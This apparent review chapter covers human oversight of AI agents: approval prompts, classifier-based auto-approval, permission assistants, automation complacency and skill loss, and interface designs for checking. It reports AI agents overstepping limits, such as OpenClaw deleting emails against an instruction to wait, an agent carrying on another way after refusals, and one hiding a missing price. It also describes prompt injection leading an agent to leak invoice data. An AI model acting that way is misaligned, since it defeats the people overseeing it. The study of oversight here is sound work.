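Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes, because overreach here means an action the user didn't request, and she might still welcome it. When the agent offered to phone the airport to confirm the flight, 30 of the 34 people who approved every action said yes. The bank account and messages were fictional, so people may have been more relaxed than with their own. Yan assigned some later recruits to the rules group without randomisation, but among the 94 people recruited before that, the difference between the rules group and the group that approved every action was even larger, at 25 points.

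### What the prompt shows

A person can read a prompt carefully and still approve something she has forbidden. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks harmless. To see why she should refuse, she would need to know how the agent made the file several steps earlier.

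To find out what a prompt should show, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, or 960 in total. Half of the requests were unsafe. Twenty people used each of four prompts:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
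| The details, the user's original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last prompt included a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. This statement appeared next to the decision buttons, and the events that supported it were highlighted. The prompt didn't indicate whether the action broke the rules.

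Unsafe approvals were less than half as common with the consequence-based prompt as with the shortest one, but decisions took twice as long. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the further gain from organising it is uncertain. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the consequence-based prompt than with the plain log, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt, so one sentence about the consequence may not be enough to explain a long chain.

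Better prompts take a lot of time if an agent shows one for every action. Suppose the office user got 200 prompts a day and responded as the volunteers did. With short descriptions, she would spend about 54 minutes on them, catch 1.8 of the four bad decisions on average and wrongly refuse about 16 good ones. With the consequence-based prompt, she would spend about 111 minutes, catch three and wrongly refuse about 28. Her real results would probably be worse, because half of the requests in the study were unsafe and people miss more errors when errors are rare.

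### How developers decide

Developers who check an agent's code carefully don't necessarily check its actions. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 105 said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

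A developer reviewing code can reread it and compare it with the old version. But to answer an approval prompt, she has to predict what a command will do before it runs, often while she is busy with something else. If the command deletes data or exposes a password, the finished code may show no sign of it.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long developers had used agents. The survey can't show which came first, and developers who often approve actions without close review may see more go wrong as a result.

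The 61 per cent may also overstate the problem. The survey asked about seven types of action and counted any developer who often approved at least one of them without close review, which can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. Developers were more cautious about letting agents read secrets and other sensitive files (21 per cent often allowed this without close review) than about letting them access the internet and outside services (36 per cent). The figures are also self-reported, and people may not remember prompts they barely noticed.

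For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handled permission requests. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. Requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges made 77 per cent more careful, and unexpected requests made 64 per cent more careful. A third said they had become less careful over time.

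This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, but it has gaps. Nearly everyone (98 per cent) was more willing to grant read-only access. An agent that can only read a file can't damage it, but if it can also send messages, it may pass on what it has read. Deadlines affect people's judgment too. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing and just test the result. Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

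A refusal may not settle what the agent does next, either. One interviewee refused several requests while fixing a program. The agent then stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits. A user who refuses a command may want the agent to find a safer way to get the same result, or to give up on that result altogether. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let people say which they mean.

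### Letting a model approve

Automatic review replaces the person who approves actions with an AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, reading and searching files needs no review. Edits inside the project folder also need none, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which keeps a history of changes. The model, called a classifier, checks most other actions, such as commands and web requests, before they run. Auto mode also suspends very broad permissions users have granted for convenience, such as permission to run any command, because these would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier.

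The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a bad action, or the web pages and files the agent has read, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. A quick check flags anything suspicious, and a slower check reasons about the flagged actions and clears most of the false alarms. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

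Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and reports that it blocked 0.4 per cent of benign actions. On a separate set of 52 real overreaching actions, it missed 17 per cent, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 per cent. An employee had refused each of the 52 actions or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out overreach that nobody noticed. A classifier might find that kind harder to spot.

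In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. In one, a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the change's earlier history.

These misses support one of the main arguments for keeping people involved. Wang and colleagues argue that a model can't reliably judge whether an action fits the user's intentions, because requests often leave out what the model would need to know. They also argue that an attacker who can fool the agent may be able to fool the model that guards it. Hiding web pages and files from the classifier reduces that danger but doesn't supply the missing information about what the user wants.

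Wang and colleagues also claimed that no product they examined relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. Auto mode comes close, although it keeps a person as a backstop.

Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where an agent's files come from and can block actions without asking anyone. In simulated attacks on one agent, the share of runs in which the agent carried out a forbidden action fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Yan cites a stress test with deliberately ambiguous instructions, in which automated permission systems missed some actions that exceeded the user's authority.

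Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn prompts off, but arguably worse for people who review every action carefully. That seems fair, though the experiments suggest careful review is hard to keep up. People in Yan's study who saw every action let 40 per cent of the overreach through. That figure isn't directly comparable with the classifier's 17 per cent, because buying travel insurance without being asked is much less alarming than deleting shared code.

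Automatic review of this kind would still let through the office user's flight and lunch, which are wrong only by her own preferences.

### Learning from past approvals

A permission assistant tries to predict what a particular user would decide. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people what data an imaginary personal assistant could share with various tools. For each item, people could choose to share it always, share it once, withhold it once or never share it. The researchers then had a language model predict some of each person's answers from their other answers and from recommendations based on people who had made similar choices.

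The assistant correctly predicted 85.1 per cent of the "always" and "never" decisions. A program that shared everything would have been right 69 per cent of the time, because that proportion of the decisions were "always". Without any of a person's past choices, the assistant did slightly worse than such a program, at 66.9 per cent. Adding that person's choices from one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7 per cent.

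The assistant was right 94.4 per cent of the time when it decided only the cases in which it was confident. But these made up 25.9 per cent of the requests, so the user would still have to answer about three-quarters of all requests. If the assistant decided every case, it would share 15.2 per cent of the data that people wanted to keep private.

An accurate prediction of what someone will click may also be a poor guide to what she wants. The participants in this study often shared more data than the task required, and an assistant that learned from their choices would overshare too. In the extreme case, an assistant trained on the clicks of a clerk who approves all four hundred requests without reading them would approve everything and predict her choices with 100 per cent accuracy.

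Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, since they may reflect only fatigue or a deadline. Yan suggests a more cautious design that would use past approvals to propose a narrow rule and ask the user to confirm it. For example, if the user has often approved messages to one colleague, the system could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about new recipients. The user would then make at least one deliberate decision about the rule.

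### Two hundred prompts or twenty

The main argument for fewer prompts is that people will read them more carefully. Suppose the office assistant could either ask about all 200 of its decisions or select the 20 that most need attention. These figures are invented to illustrate the argument:

| | 200 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions among them | 4 | 3 |
| Share of those the user catches | 20% | 80% |
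| Bad decisions caught, on average | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Bad decisions that go ahead, on average | 3.2 | 1.6 |

She catches three times as many bad decisions with a tenth of the prompts. If she never refuses a good decision, her approval rate falls from 99.6 to 88 per cent, because the shorter list contains a larger share of bad decisions and she catches more of them.

The result depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the assistant can select the right decisions. If it picked 20 at random, they would include only 0.4 bad decisions on average, and she would catch 0.32 of them, fewer than with 200 prompts. Good selection is possible for some kinds of action. If Claude Code's quick check had the same error rates in the office, it would flag about 20 of the 200 decisions, including 3.7 of the four bad ones. But that check looks for dangerous actions, while most of the assistant's bad decisions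 only go against the user's preferences, so assuming that the assistant would select even three of the four may be optimistic.

The calculation also assumes that all bad decisions are equally harmful. The bad decision that the assistant leaves off the list will go ahead unless the user finds it some other way. If that decision loses a client and the other three concern a flight, a lunch and a delivery charge, the shorter list could be worse even though she catches more mistakes.

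The most doubtful assumption is that her attention improves so much. With three bad decisions on the short list, she has to catch more than 27 per cent of them to do better than with 200 prompts. If she still caught only 20 per cent, she would stop 0.6 bad decisions instead of 0.8.

In Yan's study, the best available comparison, people blocked about 60 per cent of overreach when they saw all 18 actions and 54 per cent when a model had narrowed the list to ten, so the study found no improvement from showing fewer actions. At those rates, the office user would catch 2.4 bad decisions from 200 prompts and only 1.6 from 20.

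However, a session of 18 prompts that lasts about two minutes can't show how someone responds to 200 prompts a day for months. People get used to other warnings, so a large decline is plausible, and a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had noticed one in themselves. None of the three studies that report numbers on approvals followed the same people through hundreds of prompts, so the size of the decline is unknown.

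A more certain advantage of the shorter list is that it saves time. At 20 seconds each, 200 prompts take 67 minutes. With 20 prompts, the user could spend a minute on each and finish in 20 minutes, which would give her time to look up what the supplier had promised about the delivery charge.

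## Can a person who only watches still step in?

If the office assistant shows its user 20 prompts a day instead of 200, the other 180 decisions go ahead without her approval. At best, she can watch those and step in, which requires her to notice a problem, understand it, and stop the assistant or take over before it does much harm. Researchers have worried for decades that watching makes people worse at each of these tasks.

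### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mostly about industrial plants, is the classic statement of the problem. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with everything else, including emergencies that nobody foresaw. But automation also takes over the routine work in which operators would have practised the skills they need in an emergency.

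Experienced operators move a process to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. Beginners overcorrect, so the process swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. Operators also take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have that experience. An office has a similar problem if its longest-serving clerk learned which suppliers forget their discounts by paying invoices for years, while a new colleague has only ever supervised the assistant.

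Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing right now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge was equally doubtful about monitoring. She cites research in which, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where very little happened. An alarm therefore has to detect rare faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

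Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. The web agent that could not find the price of a child's aquarium ticket did something similar when it estimated the price and carried on. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously, which for this agent would mean stopping to report the missing price.

Her paper supports its argument with examples and doesn't measure how much skill operators lose or how quickly. Later experiments tested parts of the argument.

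### Losing track of the situation

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. The standard account, by the psychologist Mica Endsley, divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and anticipating what will happen next. The office user might see that her usual hotel is full, understand that she has nowhere to sleep in Lyon, and anticipate that the remaining rooms will go by evening. If she doesn't see that the hotel is full, she can't reach the other two levels.

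Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how this awareness changes when people do a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that gives advice based on an expert's knowledge. After the system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this delay was associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system worked. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively working out what to do to passively receiving information.

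If this explanation is right, a person can read everything on the screen and still lose track. The office user who compares flights herself has to think about when her meeting starts and how she will get to the airport. If she watches the assistant compare them, she may see the same flights without thinking about either.

In a later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the task for them. Making the decisions themselves may therefore not be enough to keep people ready to take over.

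### Better on normal days, worse when it fails

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at a given stage or took over a later stage, such as choosing an action instead of only analysing information. For each experiment, they calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if a measure tends to rise with the degree of automation.

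| Measure | Average correlation with the degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −0.24 |

More automation was thus associated with better results during normal operation and worse results when people had to do the task by hand again. These losses seemed most likely when a system went beyond analysing information and selected an action. If the same holds for the office assistant, its user will be less able to take over when it picks her flight than when it only lists the flights and trains.

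The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the loss. Only nine experiments measured how well people took over. Five found worse performance with more automation, two found no relationship, and two found better performance, though in one of these the improvement was close to zero. The average losses in takeover performance and situation awareness were statistically significant in one-sided tests, which check for an effect in only one direction, but neither would have passed the usual threshold in a two-sided test.

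Jamieson and Skraaning object in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results may not apply to complex workplaces. Only four of the 18 experiments included people who weren't students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a takeover, and it found no relationship between that performance and the degree of automation. In their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full simulator, operators had better situation awareness when procedures were more automated.

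A compromise between manual work and full automation doesn't always help. Lorenz and colleagues compared medium and high automation in a fault-finding task. When the automation failed, people with medium automation slowed down more than those with high automation. While the automation was working, the high-automation group didn't have to carry out repairs, so they could spend that time studying the faults.

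People can apparently stay well informed under high automation if the display lets them follow what is happening and they use the time saved to do so. The office user is more likely to spend that time on other work, since that is why she wanted an assistant.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's automated system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

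The NTSB found that the system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her (as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else) and never correctly predicted her path. It recognised that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in such cases, in case of a false alarm. The driver therefore got a warning only 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Uber had also disabled the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while its system was driving.

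Since the alarm came too late, safety depended on the driver watching the road. She had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her inattention as the immediate cause, but also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one. Its managers could review video of the drivers at work but seldom did.

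The crash illustrates failed monitoring but is weak evidence about lost skill, because the driver presumably still knew how to brake. Training her to drive better would not have helped. An earlier warning, a colleague in the next seat or a manager who watched the videos might have. The case also can't show how often safety drivers fail, because federal investigators don't examine uneventful trips.

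### From approving to watching

Users of AI agents are choosing to move from approving actions to monitoring them, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses how people use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

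Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Beginners check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation is plausible, and it counts against the idea that people who turn off approvals have simply stopped paying attention.

There are other explanations, some of which Anthropic mentions. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asks for approval by default, so some people may have wanted automatic approval from the start but taken a while to find the setting.

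The rise could also partly reflect who kept using the product. The figures cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Most casual users would never reach that number.

The averages also don't show that people interrupted more in the sessions they approved automatically. Suppose experienced users approve everything automatically in 40 per cent of sessions and never interrupt those, but interrupt 15 per cent of turns in the rest. If all sessions have the same number of turns, the overall rate is 0.6 × 15, or 9 per cent. The published averages would then look the same, even though nobody was watching the automatic sessions. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to report the interruption rate separately for sessions with automatic approval.

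People don't always interrupt because they have caught a mistake. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32 per cent) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent came from people who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. Some users stopped it because they had enough help to continue alone. We can't tell whether 9 per cent is a lot or far too little without knowing how many turns needed an interruption.

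The agent also stops to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and these questions increased faster than human interruptions as tasks got harder. The most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Stopping to ask helps a person who isn't watching closely, because the question brings her attention back to the work. But it can't help with an error the agent doesn't recognise, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments.

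Watching can also take longer than it used to. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half-hour Bainbridge gave for effective monitoring, although an agent that constantly reads and edits files gives its user more to look at than a quiet control panel does. The figures also come from software work, where people can test the result before releasing it, which they can't do with a payment or an email that has already been sent.

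### The inbox that would not stop shrinking

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta who works on AI safety, asked an agent called OpenClaw to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026), but it began deleting messages anyway.

Yue tried to stop the agent from her phone but couldn't. In *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, a Fortune column, Ahmed (2026) quotes her as writing that she "had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb". TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, but a technology conference speaker quoted by Ahmed said that it deleted Yue's entire inbox. The lower figure seems safer, since the speaker was making a general point about trust.

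Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she gave it access to her real one, which was much larger. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects". When a conversation gets too long for a model to process at once, an agent may compact it by replacing older messages with a summary. If the summary leaves out the user's instruction to wait, the model no longer has that instruction when it chooses its next action.

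Her test was sensible, but it could not reveal a problem that appeared only with a large inbox. Weeks of good results probably also made her overconfident. A month without an expensive error misleads people in the same way, by making every check seem like a waste of time.

Yan uses the incident to distinguish a written instruction from an enforced limit. "Confirm before acting" is text that a model may lose or fail to follow. An enforced limit is part of the software around the model, which can block every unconfirmed deletion, whatever the model produces. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again. Unless somebody changes the software, that promise protects the user no better than the original instruction did.

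Unlike the driver in Tempe, Yue noticed the problem in time to save at least part of her inbox. She understood it at once and knew what she wanted to do, but the control she needed was in another room. Closer attention or more practice at sorting email would not have stopped the agent sooner.

### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to point out possible growths during the examination. They analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before the centres introduced the system with those from the three months after.

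In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations before they began working with AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. This suggests that doctors did worse without AI once they had become used to working with it. It doesn't mean that AI made colonoscopies worse overall, because the comparison left out the examinations in which doctors used it.

The researchers did not randomly assign some centres to carry on without AI, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the result. The later patients might have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors might have been busier. Even if AI was the cause, the figures don't show whether the doctors lost skill or formed a new habit, such as waiting for the system to highlight something. A habit might disappear after a few days without the system, while lost skill would probably take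 longer to rebuild.

Someone who has never learned the task may never develop the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 software developers, mostly junior, to complete a task with a programming library they didn't know. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI.

The group with AI scored 50 per cent on average, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it, and did not finish the task significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise a coding agent. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code. But they had chosen how to use it, so they may have been more eager to learn.

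Shen and Tamkin's study is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the colonoscopy study because it assigned people at random. But it covers only one short session with an immediate quiz, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last, or whether people who use AI every day catch up by completing more tasks.

### Does oversight weaken the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that supervising agents wears down the attention, judgment and expertise that supervision requires, and that current ways of building and deploying agents make this worse. As agents become more capable, their users have fewer chances to exercise their own judgment and are less prepared for a rare failure.

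Mitchell and colleagues add that the damage could spread to the agents, because developers often train and evaluate models using people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even easier to approve without thinking. The researchers don't claim to have observed this loop.

Mitchell and colleagues also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions across many steps while the user tries to keep up. They partly accept another objection, that better tools and clearer records will solve the problem, but point out that a tired or inexperienced user still has to understand what the tools show.

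The evidence supports some parts of this position better than others. The quiz results make it likely that relying on AI can slow learning, and the colonoscopy study suggests that even experts may do worse when they lose their aid. The studies of situation awareness make it plausible that people who watch are slower to take over, at least in simple tasks. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but reduced connectivity while using the model doesn't necessarily mean that these people have lost any ability.

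None of these studies tests the slogan directly. The Polish doctors and the junior developers were doing a task with help, not supervising an agent that did it alone. To test the slogan, researchers could first measure how well people find a set of agent errors. Some of those people would then supervise agents for several months while the others did the same work by hand, and everyone would be tested again. If the supervisors' scores fell relative to the others', that would strongly support the slogan.

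Supervision could also teach people to recognise an agent's mistakes. Someone who has watched an agent for 750 sessions may know its typical mistakes much better than a beginner, even if her own programming skills have declined. The rising interruption rate is consistent with this, but harder tasks could also explain it. It therefore seems reasonable for organisations to plan for the risk of skill loss, but it is too early to say that overseeing agents generally makes people worse at overseeing them.

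### Practice without the aid

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise in a simulator. Because nobody can simulate unknown faults, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She noted that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the largest investment in training.

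Mitchell and colleagues make similar recommendations for AI agents. They say people should regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. They also recommend that organisations enforce breaks and divide long supervision jobs into shifts, since practice does not relieve exhaustion.

Practice would take the office user fairly little time. If each invoice takes two minutes, she would spend 50 minutes handling all 25 herself on one day a month. In a month of 22 working days, that is about 4.5 per cent of the time she would need to do all the invoices by hand. She would also see what normal invoices look like, which might help her recognise an odd one. But neither paper establishes how much practice is enough, and a monthly session might be too little for a skill that fades quickly.

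An organisation should decide which tasks a person would have to take over if the assistant failed, and concentrate practice on those. A surgeon or a pilot can't wait for a repair, so they need to be able to continue by hand. A user who can wait a day for somebody to repair the assistant may not need to know how to reconcile invoices quickly.

### Pause and undo

Unlike aircraft in flight, most office agents can stop. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive, because the operator can then work out what happened without the pressure of a fault that is still making things worse.

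A pause control is useful only if the user can reach it in time. Suppose an agent deletes two emails a second, and its user needs ten seconds to notice and another 90 to get to her computer. By then, it has deleted 200 emails. If she could stop it from her phone five seconds after noticing, she would lose 30. If the software paused the agent after every ten deletions until she confirmed, she would lose at most ten, even if she were asleep.

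The button should act on the software that runs the agent and cut off its access to email, payments and other tools. A "stop" message is just another instruction, which the agent may not process until it has finished what it is doing. Stopping can also leave work half done. If the agent has cancelled one hotel but not yet booked another, the user needs to know right away, because she may assume that everything is safely on hold.

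Undo helps when the pause comes too late. If deleted messages stay in a bin for 30 days, the user has a month to recover them instead of a few seconds. But if a client's note goes into the bin with 160 other messages, the user may not notice it's missing before the software deletes it for good.

Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That estimate relies on its own model's judgment of individual actions, nearly half of which were in software engineering. The office assistant pays up to 25 invoices a day, about an eighth of its decisions, and the user can't easily reverse those payments. A person who only watches will often be too late to stop them, so the assistant has to hold each payment for a while or ask her first.

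## Which interface designs make people check better?

Holding a payment gives the user time to check it, but they may still approve it without looking closely. To make people check more carefully, some designs have them decide before they see the system's recommendation. Others explain the recommendation, show how confident the system is, let people edit its plan, or plant errors for them to find.

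### Better than people, worse than the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI did separately and together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

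The researchers compared the experiments using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. It was 0.64 when they compared the combination with people alone, and −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) against the better of the two. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, the combination would score 6.4 points more than people alone but 2.3 points less than the better performer.

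The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team saw both patterns on two tasks that used the same screen. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people reached 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

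Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating things, such as text or images (*g* = 0.19), than at choosing between options (*g* = −0.27). The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Checking is closer to choosing between options than to creating things. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

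The loss seems to persist with newer systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that it did not appear when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. But it did appear in the same researchers' later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers, so the exact values need caution.

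In the newer analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only an association. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect, though it had just three experiments with a fixed division of this kind. The result is still plausible, because a reviewer who repeats the AI's work can't correct mistakes she would make too. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how the two sets of errors must be related for a combination to outperform both the person and the AI alone. Current models did not naturally meet these conditions in forecasting tasks, and prompts designed to make their errors differ from people's had little effect.

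### Thinking before seeing the advice

A recommendation can replace a person's own search for evidence, so one remedy is to make people think before they see the recommendation. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions. Doctors already use some, including checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that had little but tasted similar. A simulated AI recommended a swap and explained it, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the recommendation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs:

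- they answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer;
- they waited 30 seconds for the recommendation;
- they saw the recommendation only if they clicked a button.

| | No AI | Recommendation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | | 64% | 48% |

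The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong. But people with no AI still did much better on those meals, and across all meals the forcing designs made no significant difference. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show which is best.

The averages imply that people did slightly worse with the forcing designs when the AI was right, picking the right ingredient about 67 per cent of the time instead of 72. This gap could be due to chance, but if it is real, the designs raise accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lower it by five when the AI is right, so they help overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 per cent of the time. The office assistant is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Making its user wait 30 seconds before each of her 200 daily decisions would take 100 minutes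 and might increase her errors. Waiting before only the 20 decisions with a high risk of error would take ten minutes and could be worthwhile. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest saving the strongest measures for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

The researchers split people by their "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy mental effort. When the AI was wrong, both groups became better at picking the right ingredient, but only people who enjoyed mental effort became significantly better at getting the whole swap right, from 2 to 11 per cent. The others went from 3 to 6 per cent, which could be chance.

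People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who enjoyed mental effort gained the most from these designs but also trusted and liked them less. In general, people handled the AI's wrong recommendations best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses a design by asking users which they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets the most errors through.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that save work

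In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations help people spot an AI's bad reasoning, with about 100 people for each version of three tasks. In two tasks, people judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. In the third, they answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that nobody could do well just by following the AI.

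People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence judged 89 per cent of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84 per cent for the AI alone and 82 per cent for people alone. When the words behind the recommendation were highlighted, people judged 88 per cent correctly. None of the explanations, including those written by a person, significantly improved accuracy in any task.

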